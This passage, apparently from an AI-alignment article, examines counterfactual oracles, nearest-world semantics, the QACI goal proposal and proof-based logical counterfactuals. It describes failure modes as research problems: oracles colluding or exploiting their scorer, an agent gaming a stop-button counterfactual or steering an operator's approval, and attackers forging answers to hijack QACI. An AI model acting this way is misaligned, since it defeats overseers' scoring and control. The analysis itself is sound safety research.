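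A single answer can still do a lot of damage. Armstrong and O'Rourke assume that nothing can manipulate the automatic system that scores the oracle. If that system has a security flaw, the highest-scoring answer might be text that exploits the flaw and sets the score to the maximum. The oracle doesn't know whether an erasure will happen, so it gives the same text either way, and people usually read it. The text would at least look strange, so they might notice.

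### Oracles that influence one another

Suppose two counterfactual oracles forecast the profit of the same company, with separate random erasures. When the first oracle's forecast is erased, investors still read the second's, so the first has to predict a profit of 4.2 + 0.6 × the second's forecast. The same holds with the oracles swapped. If erasures are rare, both forecasts settle at 10.5, even if neither oracle knows that the other exists. This is the self-fulfilling prophecy that erasure was meant to prevent.

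Armstrong and O'Rourke warn of a similar mistake with a single question. If people respond to an erasure by asking a second oracle, the first oracle will predict a world in which they read the second oracle's answer. People should instead leave the question unanswered after an erasure.

Oracles might also cooperate deliberately. Oracle A earns nothing when people read its answer, but that answer could make the world easier to predict for oracle B, whose own answer has been erased. B's answers could do the same for A. Each would give up a little accuracy and gain more from the other's help. An oracle that considers only how its current answer affects its own score has no reason to cooperate, since helping the other doesn't cause the other to help. An oracle that follows functional decision theory might cooperate if it expects the other to reason the same way.

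Limiting the length of answers doesn't rule this out. Armstrong and O'Rourke describe a question with 1,024 possible answers, where the designers trust messages of up to 5 bits. The designers could have two oracles supply 5 bits each. But if nobody can check the first half before the second arrives, the oracles could jointly write a dangerous 10-bit message even though each half is harmless. In the worst case, many small oracles could together give instructions for building a larger AI that rewards them all.

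A single oracle can cooperate with its own later runs if its reward adds up over many questions, because an answer it gives now can make later questions easier. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore require each question to be a separate episode with its own reward. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* treats whether the reward is limited to one episode as one of three separate properties of an oracle, along with whether it reasons causally and whether it predicts the real world or a counterfactual one. Erasure alone determines only the last of these.

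The simplest fix for the two profit forecasters is to use one random draw for all oracles, so that all their answers disappear together. This requires everyone who runs an oracle to cooperate. A designer could instead have each oracle assume that no oracle gives an answer, but people who had lost all their forecasts might well build a new oracle, so the assumption would have to cover future oracles too. Another proposal is for each oracle to suppose that its own algorithm outputs a blank, which would also blank every copy of it. That supposition is a logical counterfactual, which has its own difficulties. Bengio and colleagues leave the case of several interacting predictors to future work.

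### Too few erasures to learn from

The counterfactual oracle learns only from erased answers. Suppose it makes quarterly forecasts for 26 companies, or 104 a year, and 1% are erased. It would get about one scored answer a year and need about 960 years to collect 1,000. If the chance of erasure were one in a billion, it would almost never get a scored answer. An event that rare can still guide an agent that plans with a model of the world, but not one that learns by trial and error.

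Designers could erase more answers, especially early on. An erased question is in effect a training example, so they could train the oracle on thousands of questions before anyone relies on it. But every erasure leaves someone without an answer, and people will be least willing to accept this when the question is urgent. If a flood agency cancels erasures whenever the river is high, the erasures are no longer independent of what the oracle predicts. The oracle is then never scored on forecasts made during high water, and has no incentive to make them accurate.

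Holtman proposes a version in which erasures happen only in the agent's planning world. People can then read every answer, while the oracle still works out what would happen if nobody read it. This solves the shortage but loses the main advantage of real erasures, which is that they test the oracle's model of an unread answer against what actually happens.

### Who acts in the erased world?

An oracle that isn't trying to manipulate anyone can still pass on manipulation by others. In the market with 26 companies, a company can tell from the missing forecast that an erasure has happened. Suppose it then spends 1 unit to raise its recorded profit by 1. If 1% of quarters have erasures, this costs 0.01 per quarter on average. The oracle learns to forecast a profit 1 unit higher, and in the other 99% of quarters the higher forecast raises the actual profit by 0.6. The company gains about 59 times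 what it spends. If erasures are rarer, the company spends even less on average, but the oracle takes longer to learn the inflated figure.

A more serious version involves another AI. Suppose people ask the oracle to predict the text of a research paper that will appear ten years from now. If somebody builds a hostile AI in the ten years after an erasure, that AI could write the paper so that anyone who reads it in the world without the erasure will build the same AI. The oracle would predict the text correctly, and people in that world would read it.

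The hostile AI would have to spend resources in its own world to gain influence in one where the erasure never happened. This is rational under only some decision theories, so the danger depends partly on how such an AI would reason. Users could lower the risk by asking only for short answers about the near future, but critics expect users to ask for longer answers about the more distant future because those would be more useful.

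## Supposing the nearest world in which the event differs

Designers can arrange for some future answers to go unread, but they can't arrange for last Tuesday to have gone differently. People still talk about what would have happened, and most philosophers explain such talk with possible worlds, meaning complete ways that things could have been. Robert Stalnaker proposed in 1968 that "if A, then C" is true when C holds in the world most similar to ours where A holds. David Lewis's version, from 1973, allows ties. If the composers Bizet and Verdi had been compatriots, they might both have been French or both Italian, and Lewis can count the two worlds as equally near. (If A holds in no possible world, both accounts make every such statement true, so they are no use for suppositions that contradict mathematics.)

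### What makes one world nearer than another

The philosopher Kit Fine argued in 1975 that similarity between worlds can't mean everyday resemblance. "If Nixon had pressed the button, there would have been a nuclear holocaust" seems true, but a world where Nixon pressed the button and the signal failed would look much more like ours than one where the holocaust happened.

In *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow* (1979), Lewis replied by comparing four worlds where Nixon presses the button. The example assumes deterministic laws and a launch system in perfect order. A "miracle" is an event that breaks the laws of the actual world.

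| World | Miracles | Match with actual facts |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A few extra neurons fire, Nixon presses, the missiles launch | One small | Perfect until just before the press |
| 2. Nixon presses and no law is ever broken | None | Never perfect, even in the remote past |
| 3. As in 1, but the signal vanishes in the wire | Two small | Perfect until just before the press, then approximate |
| 4. As in 3, but every trace of the press vanishes too | One small, one enormous | Perfect before the press and again soon after it |

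People who find Fine's sentence true have the first world in mind. Lewis therefore looked for a ranking that makes it the nearest:

1. Above all, avoid large and widespread miracles.
2. Next, make the region of perfect match as large as possible.
3. Next, avoid even small miracles.
4. Give approximate similarity little or no weight.

World 4 fails on the first count, world 2 on the second and world 3 on the third.

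The ranking also matters for AI goals. Suppose designers penalize the factory agent with the waste tank for any harm that would have followed if someone had pressed its off button. Under everyday resemblance, the nearest world is one where the signal fails and the tank stays shut, so the agent receives no penalty. Under Lewis's ranking, a failed signal would need a second miracle, so the nearest world is one where the tank empties into the river and the agent is penalized.

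Lewis thinks different contexts can call for different orderings of worlds. Suppose Jim and Jack quarreled yesterday and Jack is still furious. If Jim asked for help today, Jack would refuse. But Jim is too proud to ask after a quarrel, so if he asked, there would have to have been no quarrel, and Jack would help. Lewis accepts each conclusion in a suitable context, and offers his ranking only for the usual context. "If the operators had not pressed the button" can likewise mean that they had the same worries but held back, or that they had nothing to worry about.

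### The case for nearest worlds

This account fits the way people reason. "If I had struck the match, it would have lit" can be true while "if I had soaked the match and struck it, it would have lit" is false, because the match is dry in the nearest worlds where I strike it. In *Similarity accounts of counterfactuals*, Hájek (2025), a critic of this approach, grants that philosophers agree on it to an unusual extent, but adds that similarity deserves no credit for getting the logic right, since ranking worlds by smelliness would give the same rules of inference.

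A bigger attraction for designers is that the agent doesn't have to explain away what it has observed, just as the juror who imagined the closest world didn't have to suppose a conspiracy. In the factory example, conditioning on "no press" suggested that the building was empty. The nearest world without the six o'clock press matches ours until an operator's hand stops just before pressing, and the building is still full of people.

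The arm that presses the button on tails gains nothing either. The coin has landed by the time the arm moves, so the coin also lands tails in the nearest world without a press. Building the arm is therefore worth 5, the same as watching. Intervention gave the same answer but required a causal graph. Here the agent needs only the laws of nature and the facts, although these would be hard to obtain for any real factory.

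### The latest possible departure

The second rule in Lewis's ranking has an odd effect. Hájek did not click his fingers at any time last year. The ranking implies that if he had, he would have done it at the last moment of New Year's Eve, because a click then preserves the longest match with actual history. It also implies that if billions of other people who didn't click had done so too, they would all have clicked at the same instant.

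Hájek also considers a radioactive atom that didn't decay last year. It was less likely to decay in the last second of the year than in any other, yet a decay in that second again ranks as the most similar outcome. His general method for finding counterexamples is to look for cases where the most similar outcome is improbable.

An agent that searches hard would look for cases like the following. Suppose its score depends on how safely its machinery would have stopped if somebody had pressed the stop button at some time during an eight-hour shift. Nobody pressed it, so in the nearest world where somebody did, the press comes in the final second. The agent can run the machinery dangerously for almost the whole shift and still score well by slowing it down just before the end.

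An optimizer can also change which world is nearest. Suppose an agent must carry out whichever project its operator would have approved by noon, and she approves neither. She much prefers project A, but the form for A is in another building, five minutes away. The agent finds project B easier, so it leaves the form for B on her desk with a pen. A world where she signs B can match ours until a second before noon. A world where she signs A must differ from ours at least five minutes earlier, because she has to get the form. The nearest world is therefore one where she approves B, even if she was 99% likely to choose A had she chosen at all.

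A late departure from the actual world can even bring back a problem with intervention. If an operator pushes the button, a world where the mechanism jams matches ours for slightly longer than one where the operator doesn't push it. An agent told to suppose that the button stayed up would then suppose that it jammed, and would again prepare for operators with bombs.

Hájek would replace similarity with chance. On his account, "if X, then Y" is true only if the chance of Y given X was 1 shortly before X, when things could still have gone either way. He accepts that almost no everyday counterfactual passes this test, but a designer could score the agent on the chances instead. Project A would then get a weight of 99%, and the form on the desk would help the agent only to the extent that it changed what the operator was likely to sign.

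But this is conditioning again, with the evidence limited to what had happened by a chosen time. If the coin lands before that time, the arm gains nothing. If it lands afterwards, "no press" again implies heads and the arm is worth 10, so an agent that can delay the toss can restore the exploit.

Lewis meant his ranking to keep the past fixed, but Elga argues in *Statistical Mechanics and the Asymmetry of Counterfactual Dependence* that it doesn't for many ordinary irreversible processes. If he is right, an agent could not safely assume that the nearest world shares our history.

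### A goal built on a replaced file

The most detailed attempt to build an AI's goal on a replaced fact is QACI, short for "question-answer counterfactual interval". Leake and Persson wrote it out as mathematics in *formalizing the qaci alignment formal goal* (2023). QACI needs a measure of how close a changed world is to the actual one, though it doesn't use Lewis's ranking.

The physical part is simple. Before anyone launches the AI, a user generates a large random file and looks at it. It contains noise, so nothing more happens. If it had contained a readable question, the user would have spent about a week on it and saved an answer. The AI's goal depends on what that answer would have been, which the mathematics defines in five steps:

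1. Find our world among all the universes that a computer could simulate. To mark it, the designers save two huge stretches of data, such as a copy of Wikipedia and the AI's own code, one before the random file and one after.
2. Find the random file. A program f splits the state of the world into the file, b, and everything else, τ.
3. Replace it. A second program, g, combines τ with a different file b′ of the same length, such as "return a good scoring of actions" followed by zeros. Applying f to the result must give back b′ and τ.
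4. Run the changed world forward and find the answer.
5. Read the answer as a function that gives each of the AI's possible actions a score from 0 to 1. The AI outputs one action that it expects to score well, and halts.

The answer can include further questions to the same user, so one week can lead to another. In *an evangelion dialogue explaining the qaci alignment plan*, Leake describes large networks of such weeks, with enough duplication that the process continues even if a truck hits the user in one of them.

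Many pairs of programs can pass the test in step 3, so each gets a weight. Write ω for the original world and ω′ for the changed one. The weight is roughly:

simplicity of (f, g) × closeness of ω in time × S(ω, ω′) ÷ running time of f and g

The last two terms are an average over all possible replacement files. The measure of shared history is:

S(ω, ω′) = Σ P(v) × P(ω | v) × P(ω′ | v), summed over earlier states v

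S is large when both worlds are likely to develop from the same past. This resembles Lewis's second rule but doesn't require a miracle. If the file came from quantum noise, the changed world may be another branch of a quantum universe, as Leake suggests in *QACI: the problem of blob location, causality, and counterfactuals*. A readable question is just as likely to come out of the noise as any other particular string. Because the user looks at the file as soon as it exists, the file has by then left few traces that would contradict the replacement.

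The timing also protects the user. The AI doesn't exist during that week, so it can't flatter or threaten the person who writes the answer.

### Attacks on the search for the file

The AI or anyone else can interfere with the search. In the dialogue, Leake concedes that step 3 leaves f and g many degrees of freedom, "perhaps too much", because it requires only that f recover the same pair. For instance, f could leave out who is sitting at the keyboard, and g could then fill in somebody else. The terms for shared history and running time are meant to give such pairs little weight, but they don't exclude them.

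An AI could attack more directly by filling the future with fake answers, files that look like the user's reply and contain a scoring function it likes. Leake and Persson have three defenses. The second stretch of saved data must come later than the question, which ties the question to a time before the launch. The answer must carry a signature computed from the answer and the question, so that a random string won't pass for an answer. Finally, for each pair of programs, only the matching worlds closest in time count.

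The last defense is weaker than it sounds, because it applies to each pair separately. A different pair may match only the fakes, and then the earliest fake is the closest match. Closeness in time also trades off against simplicity. Under the weights Leake and Persson sketch, adding one bit to the description of the programs divides the weight by 4, and so does doubling the delay. If the user answers after a week, a fake that takes ten fewer bits to describe could appear after 1,024 weeks, about 20 years, and have the same weight.

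Ten bits is a small saving. Specifying one computer among a billion takes about 30 bits, and an AI that put its fake on every computer would make it available at locations that are much simpler to specify. Leake and Persson let the searches for the question and the answer share information about how the data is stored. This favors an answer stored in the same way as the question, but an attacker could copy that format.

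The signature doesn't stop a capable attacker either. It has to be easy enough for the user to compute but too hard for the AI. Leake and Persson suggest using a function that needs a quantum computer and restricting the AI to ordinary computers, but a later AI might not be restricted this way.

### Giving weight to strange worlds

The search covers every computable universe, so it will also find matches that have nothing to do with the user. Some are what Leake calls naive mislocations, such as a string in a distant place that fits by accident. The hope is that their scores are noise and average out. *a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI*, an earlier version of the plan, warned that such matches could instead drown out the signal completely.

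Adversarial matches don't average out. Suppose the user's answer has 60% of the weight and an attacker's has 40%. The user scores the best action 0.9 and a harmless-looking action 0.3. The attacker scores the harmless-looking action 1 and everything else 0. Under simple averaging, the best action gets 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 and the harmless-looking one gets 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.58, so the attacker wins with a minority of the weight. The user would have won by 0.6 to 0.4 by scoring the two actions 1 and 0, but that would have required recognizing the harmless-looking action as a trap.

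Leake considers giving extreme scores less weight, or giving each scoring function a limited number of votes. Leake and Persson also mention Rose, a bargaining rule meant to reduce the power of threats, but aren't sure they would use it. None of these rules helps much if attackers hold nearly all the weight. Leake asks whether alien superintelligences could forge any file by trying every possibility across the branches of a quantum universe, and leaves the answer to someone who knows more physics.

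Leake also lists as an open problem that somebody might launch a hostile AI during the user's week. Critics had raised this too, since such an AI could work out that it was inside a supposition and write the answer itself. That answer would be close in time, in the right place and correctly signed. One reader of the dialogue objected that the AI would probably have to be strongly superintelligent for the plan to work at all, and preferred a system whose abilities people could increase gradually.

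In announcing the founding of the nonprofit *Orthogonal*, Leake called QACI its foremost agenda and expected significant progress within "months to years". Leake's profile lists the role of head of research there, but the latest public version of the mathematics seems to be the one from 2023.

### What designers would have to fix in advance

An ordering of worlds can resist an agent's search only if the agent can't change the world from which distance is measured. Lewis measures from the actual world, which the agent was changing when it put a form on the operator's desk. QACI starts from a moment before the launch, which seems right. The designers would also have to specify the exact change and when it happens. "The contact stays open at six o'clock" leaves an agent fewer options than "nobody presses the button during the shift".

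The trade-offs are harder to fix. Lewis's strict ranking helps here, because no gain on a lower rule can make up for a loss on a higher one. If QACI ranked closeness in time strictly above simplicity, the attacker would gain nothing from its ten bits. But then a program f long enough to contain a made-up answer could "find" it a second after the question and outrank the program that finds the user's real one. Leake rejected a different change to the search for a similar reason, because programs could return the data as constants without looking for it in the world.

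Designers could instead accept only answers that appear within a week and only programs below a certain length. To choose that length, they would need to know how many bits it takes to describe a laptop's memory in terms of fundamental physics. A length limit that is too low excludes the user, and one that is too high admits made-up answers. The number of bits also depends on the programming language they use. The early sketch of QACI warned that such details of encoding could dominate the result, and switching languages can easily change a description's length by more than ten bits.

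## Logical counterfactuals built from proofs

A ranking of possible worlds doesn't help when a supposition contradicts mathematics. This happens often with computer programs. A deterministic program has only one possible output for a given input, so no possible world fits the supposition "if this program had output something else". Such a supposition is called a logical counterfactual. One example is the proposal that each oracle suppose its own algorithm outputs a blank.

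*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) uses a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy to show why an agent might need such suppositions. Two identical deterministic programs each choose whether to cooperate or defect, and they can't communicate. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0.

An agent that reasons by intervention sets its own action and leaves the copy's alone. If the copy cooperates with probability p, cooperating is worth 2p and defecting is worth 3p + (1 − p) = 2p + 1. Defecting looks better for every p, so both programs defect and get 1. But the outcomes worth 3 and 0 can never happen, because two copies of a program with the same input always give the same output. The causal graph has no arrow between the two bodies, so changing one body's action breaks the logical link between their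 actions.

Conditioning on the agent's action preserves the link between the agent and its copy, since the agent's cooperation is perfect evidence that the copy cooperates. But an agent that can work out its own output gives every other action a probability of zero, so probabilities conditional on those actions become 0/0, which is undefined.

Many decision theorists accept the result of intervention and hold that defecting is rational even against a copy. Soares and Fallenstein disagree and add that the opponent doesn't have to be an exact copy. An agent can be in a similar position with its own programmers if they know its code well enough to predict its actions 90% of the time.

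### Supposing a different output of a shared computation

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) proposes that the agent suppose a different output for the computation that both programs run, then recompute everything that depends on that output. If the shared computation outputs "cooperate", both programs cooperate and get 2. If it outputs "defect", both get 1. The agent therefore cooperates.

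The agent still ignores coincidences. If a calculator in Paris and one in Tokyo both happen to be pink, supposing that the Paris one is green doesn't change the color of the Tokyo one. But if they are both computing 6288 + 1048, supposing that the sum has a different answer changes what both display.

Yudkowsky and Soares write the value of an action a as E[V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a)]. Here V is the agent's utility, P is its beliefs, G is a graph of what depends on what, and x is its observations. This is the intervention from earlier sections, except that it sets the output of a computation instead of the movement of a body.

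G has to include arrows for logical dependence. Researchers have a good account of how to infer causal arrows from observation and experiment, but Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that nobody has one for logical arrows, and they call this perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. They also considered an operator that would take any mathematical sentence and return the agent's beliefs supposing that sentence is true, but they didn't know how to define one.

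Soares and Fallenstein write that, to draw the graph, the agent would have to recognize its own algorithm even when somebody has written it in another programming language or deliberately disguised it. It would also have to handle an opponent that copies it 80% of the time and does the opposite otherwise, and programs that only roughly model what it will do. If the agent fails to recognize a disguised copy of itself, the graph will be missing an arrow, and the agent will treat the copy's action as fixed and defect.

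Yudkowsky and Soares regard the difficulty as technical, because people already reason fairly well about impossible suppositions. Computer scientists can describe how internet security would fail if P equaled NP, and a proof that P and NP differ wouldn't make that description seem wrong. An agent also needs only a narrow class of these suppositions, those about its own output. This is a reason to expect that a usable definition exists, but a designer who puts a logical counterfactual into a goal still has to supply one.

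### Would a possible supposition do the job?

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz asks why the agent has to suppose anything impossible. It could instead suppose "I am the kind of agent who cooperates in this situation". Even if that is false, it is not impossible, since agents of that kind could exist.

Schwarz also doubts that the impossible version has a clear meaning. When mathematicians suppose that there is a largest prime, they accept everything that follows, including a contradiction. By that standard, if the shared computation had output "defect", the copy would have both defected and cooperated. It is also unclear what would stay fixed under the supposition. The same program's choice in an unrelated situation might or might not change too.

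Yudkowsky and Soares had considered a similar alternative, in which the agent supposes that it uses a different decision function. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor forecasts the output of the function the player really uses, so the player would also have to suppose that the forecast matches the replacement function's output. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that this brings back the original difficulty.

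Schwarz's suggestion can handle more cases than this reply allows. If the predictor studied the player last week, a player with a different character at that time would have caused a different forecast through ordinary causation. The same is true of a copy made from the agent. The suggestion fails when nothing in the past connects the two programs, for example when two people independently write programs that compute the same function. It also requires designers to say when the agent's character began to differ and what else about its history would have changed, the same questions that made nearest worlds difficult.

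Logicians call a conditional with an impossible antecedent a counterpossible, and they still study them, as in *Stratified Counterpossible Logic* (2026). One older approach, which Daniel Nolan defended in 1997, adds impossible worlds to David Lewis's possible ones. A designer who used it would need to rank both possible and impossible worlds by nearness.

### Agents that search for proofs

Soares and Fallenstein also describe a way to do without the graph. The agent has a description of its environment and of its own program, and it looks for proofs in Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers that is strong enough to reason about programs. It chooses as follows:

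1. List the possible outcomes from best to worst.
2. For each outcome in turn, go through the available actions.
3. Take the first action for which arithmetic proves "if my program outputs this action, I get this outcome".
4. If no such proof exists, take a default action.

Soares and Fallenstein's *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* applies this to the copy's dilemma. The agent starts with the outcome worth 3, but finds no proof that either action leads to it, because the copy would make the same choice. It then moves on to the outcome worth 2, finds a proof that cooperating leads to it, and cooperates. The agent doesn't need to be told where its copies are, because any valid proof about the environment takes them into account, however they are disguised.

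The method also protects the agent from blackmail that works on agents that reason by intervention. In one example, a researcher who can predict the agent perfectly has a computer virus that would cost each of them $150 million. The researcher releases it only if the agent would then pay $100 million to stop it. An agent that intervenes on its own action would pay, because it prefers losing $100 million to losing $150 million, so the researcher releases the virus. The proof-based agent first looks for a way to lose nothing, and finds a proof that a program that refuses to pay never gets blackmailed. It therefore refuses, and the researcher doesn't release the virus. Schwarz considers refusing insane for an agent that is already being blackmailed, because it can no longer avoid the blackmail. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that agents with a policy of refusing end up richer.

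No real computer could run this procedure, since it would have to determine whether a proof exists among infinitely many candidates. Soares and Fallenstein offer it as a definition of the best action, which practical methods could approximate.

### The five-and-ten problem

Using proofs to define counterfactuals creates a problem because, in logic, "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false, whatever B is. If we can prove in arithmetic that an agent won't take an action, we can also prove that the action would lead to any outcome at all.

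Demski and Garrabrant show how this can ruin a very easy decision. An agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and cares only about money. The environment is a program that pays 5 if the agent outputs 5, and 10 if it outputs 10. The agent's own program has three lines:

1. Spend some time searching for a proof of a sentence of the form "if I take the 5, I get x, and if I take the 10, I get y", where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10.
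2. If the search finds such a proof with x greater than y, take the 5.
3. Otherwise, take the 10.

If the proof search is long enough, the agent always takes the 5, even though one would expect it to find no proof that the 5 is better, reach the third line, and take the 10.

The reason is Löb's theorem. Suppose arithmetic can prove "if there is a proof of P, then P is true". The theorem states that arithmetic can then prove P itself.

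Let P be the sentence "if I take the 5, I get 5, and if I take the 10, I get 0". The argument then runs like this:

1. Suppose there is a proof of P. The agent's search finds it, and since 5 is greater than 0, the agent takes the 5.
2. The environment pays 5, so the first half of P is true.
3. The agent doesn't take the 10, so "if I take the 10, I get 0" has a false antecedent and counts as true.
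4. A proof of P would therefore make P true. Arithmetic can prove this much just from the text of the two programs.
5. By Löb's theorem, arithmetic can prove P. The agent finds the proof and takes the 5.

The conditional "if I take the 10, I get 0" is true only because the agent never takes the 10, which makes it a spurious counterfactual. The argument is valid at every step, although it looks circular.

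### Why more thinking doesn't help

The proof contains no mistake, so the agent will never find one by rechecking it. Experience can't correct the agent either, because it never takes the 10 and so never sees the result of doing so.

A longer search makes the outcome worse. If the agent stops early, it misses the proof and takes the 10 by default, but if it keeps searching, it finds the proof and takes the 5. A tester who ran the agent with a short time limit would see nothing wrong.

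Demski and Garrabrant also considered making the agent slightly unsure of its situation or of its own hardware. If it is 95% sure that it faces the five-and-ten problem, the same proof can still work for that 95%. Doubts about hardware can distort what the agent expects from an action. Suppose a robot almost always turns left, and would turn right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. It expects a right turn to go badly, because a damaged robot would do many other things badly too. If this expectation is why it always turns left, its reasoning is still not sensible, even though the doubt has made every conditional well defined.

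### Searching in a different order

The original agent takes the 5 when it finds a proof and the 10 when it doesn't, and this asymmetry might seem to cause the problem. Demski and Garrabrant therefore consider an agent that searches for proofs of what both actions pay, starting with the shortest, and takes the action that pays more according to the first proof it finds. This agent takes the 10, because a short proof from the environment's program shows that taking the 5 pays 5 and taking the 10 pays 10.

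But spurious proofs can be short too, and they don't get much longer when the environment is harder to predict. Suppose the honest proof takes 50 lines and the shortest spurious one takes 500. If somebody replaces the environment with an equivalent program that is much harder to follow, the honest proof might grow to 5,000 lines while the spurious one stays near 500. The agent then finds the spurious proof first, even though the payoff for taking each bill hasn't changed.

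Soares and Fallenstein's procedure works better because it looks for proofs of the best outcomes first. Suppose arithmetic could prove that the agent won't take some action, and therefore also that this action leads to the best outcome. The agent would then take either this action or another one with a proof of the same outcome. Taking this action would make the original proof wrong, which can't happen if arithmetic is sound. So the agent either really gets the best outcome or never finds a spurious proof. In the five-and-ten problem, it first looks for a way to get 10, and takes the 10.

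This protection applies only when the procedure judges its own program. Soares and Fallenstein describe a program that always outputs Low, in an environment that pays 3 for High, 2 for Med and 1 for Low. Suppose an evaluator uses the same procedure to find the best action for this program, and considers Med before High. Arithmetic can prove that the program never outputs Med, so it can also prove "if the program outputs Med, it gets 3". The evaluator therefore reports that Med is best. This report leads to no contradiction, because the program outputs Low whatever the evaluator concludes.

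### Acting against any proof of one's own action

A more direct repair is often called playing chicken with the universe. The agent first checks whether arithmetic proves that it won't take some action. If it finds such a proof, it immediately takes that action, which would make the proved statement false. A sound system of arithmetic never proves anything false, so no such proof exists.

This fixes the five-and-ten problem. Arithmetic can prove "if I take the 10, I get 10" from the environment's program. If it could also prove "if I take the 10, I get 0", it could combine the two to prove that the agent doesn't take the 10. The agent would then take it, so arithmetic would have proved something false. The spurious proof therefore doesn't exist.

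The argument requires the action's actual utility to be provable in arithmetic, but an environment can be built where it isn't. Suppose action 2 gives a utility of 5. Action 1 gives 0 if arithmetic contains a proof that the agent avoids action 1, and 10 otherwise. Because the agent plays chicken, no such proof exists, so action 1 would give 10. To choose action 1 for that reason, the agent needs to prove "if I take action 1, there is no proof in arithmetic that I avoid it". This is equivalent to "if there is a proof in arithmetic that I avoid action 1, then I avoid it". By Löb's theorem, proving this sentence would yield a proof that the agent avoids action 1, which can't exist. The agent therefore never finds the proof it needs, and it takes action 2 and gets 5.

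*Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals* argues that playing chicken is a trick that lets an agent act as though it had forgotten what it will do, and that it would be cleaner to erase the information from which the agent could work out its own choice. In the five-and-ten problem, the agent would forget that it maximizes money and remember only that it takes the 5 with some unknown probability. It could then compare consistent worlds in which different agents make different choices. This proposal is close to Schwarz's suggestion. It depends on a rule for what to erase and is so far informal.

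### Modal fixed points

Löb's theorem can also help agents cooperate. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies programs that can read each other's code. A simple program might cooperate only with exact copies of itself. It is safe from exploitation, but it defects against a program that does the same thing in slightly different code.

The program FairBot cooperates if and only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. When two FairBots meet, a proof that both cooperate would make both cooperate, so by Löb's theorem such a proof exists. Both find it and cooperate, even if different people wrote them in different languages. As long as arithmetic is sound, no opponent can get FairBot to cooperate while defecting against it.

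FairBot also cooperates with a program that cooperates with everybody, so it earns 2 when it could have earned 3 by defecting. PrudentBot, a more careful version, cooperates only if it can also prove that the opponent would defect against a program that always defects. It therefore defects against the unconditional cooperator but still cooperates with FairBot and with itself.

Barasz and colleagues call such programs modal agents because formulas of provability logic, a type of modal logic, fully describe their behavior. Each agent's formula refers to what other agents do, and their formulas may refer back to that agent. A theorem guarantees that these circular definitions have exactly one solution, called a fixed point, which a computer can calculate.

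Fixed points therefore determine what every agent in the group actually does, even when the agents reason about one another, but not what would have happened if an agent had acted differently. The agent that settled for 5 in the last example is also a modal agent with a definite fixed point, yet it failed to recognize that action 1 would yield 10.

### Ranking counterfactuals by the length of their proofs

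Once arithmetic proves that an agent won't take an action, it proves both "if the agent takes it, it gets 10" and "if the agent takes it, it doesn't get 10". These proofs can have very different lengths, and the one that gives the action's real consequence often seems to be shorter. At a workshop of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Scott Garrabrant therefore conjectured that if the shortest proof of "if A, then B" is much shorter than the shortest proof of "if A, then not B", then B would happen if A held. The participants first suspected this was too simple to be true, but had trouble finding a counterexample.

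*A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* gives one that needs only a few lines. The environment works like this:

- If the agent takes action 1, it gets 10 if arithmetic is consistent and 0 if it isn't.
- If the agent takes action 2, it gets 5.

The agent's program is even shorter:

- If arithmetic proves "if I take action 1, I get 10", take action 1.
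- Otherwise, take action 2.

Arithmetic is consistent if it never proves a contradiction. Mathematicians are confident that it is, so action 1 would yield 10. But by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent theory of this kind can't prove its own consistency. If arithmetic could prove that action 1 yields 10, it could also prove that the agent finds this proof and takes action 1. It would then prove that the agent gets 10, and therefore that arithmetic is consistent. So there is no such proof, and the agent takes action 2 and gets 5.

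Arithmetic can, however, prove that action 1 pays 0. Suppose that the agent takes action 1 and gets 10:

1. Since it gets 10, arithmetic must be consistent.
2. Since it takes action 1, its search must have found a proof that action 1 pays 10.
3. Arithmetic can verify that search, so it proves that the agent takes action 1 and gets 10. This is exactly what we supposed.
4. Adding the supposition to arithmetic therefore can't make it inconsistent if it was consistent before. But then arithmetic plus the supposition proves its own consistency, which by Gödel's theorem means that it is inconsistent.

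The supposition is therefore false, and it is provable in arithmetic that if the agent takes action 1, it gets 0. This conditional has a proof and the competing one has none, so under the conjecture it describes what would have happened. The conjecture even implies that arithmetic would have been inconsistent if the agent had made the other choice. Limiting the agent's search to proofs of length n doesn't help, because the wrong conditional then has a proof whose length grows only logarithmically with n, while any proof that action 1 yields 10 is longer than n.

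The mistake is in the second step, which works backwards from the agent's action to its cause. Conditioning on an unpressed button led to the same kind of mistake, the conclusion that the building was empty. Intervention prevents this by cutting the link between an action and its causes, but nobody had a good way to make such a cut in a proof.

*Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* tried to save the idea by adding the facts that ought to stay fixed. The method assumes that arithmetic is consistent and that the agent takes action 1. Together, these premises lead to a contradiction, so every statement has both a proof and a disproof, but their lengths can differ. The probability of a statement is the length of its shortest disproof divided by the combined length of its shortest proof and that disproof. If the proof takes 10 lines and the disproof 990, the probability is 0.99.

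This gets the counterexample right. There is a short proof that the agent gets 10, because that follows directly from the two premises and the environment's program, whereas a proof that it gets 0 has to use Gödel's theorem. The measure also fits the way mathematicians reason. They can say a fair amount about what mathematics would be like if Fermat's Last Theorem were false, because deriving a contradiction from that assumption takes a very long proof. But the person who found the first counterexample found one to this version too.

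*Counterfactual Induction* later built proof length into a variant of logical inductors, which are programs that assign probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them. The variant gives well-defined answers about impossible worlds, but the earlier attempts showed that well-defined answers can still be wrong.

### Who could exploit a spurious counterfactual?

Anyone who designs the agent's environment could exploit this ambiguity. A seller who wants the agent to take the $5 bill rather than the $10 can make the program that sets the payoffs harder to analyze, so that the agent finds a spurious proof before the intended one. An opponent can also tie payoffs to what the agent can prove, as in the Troll Bridge problem, where a troll blows up a bridge if the agent crosses it because of inconsistent reasoning.

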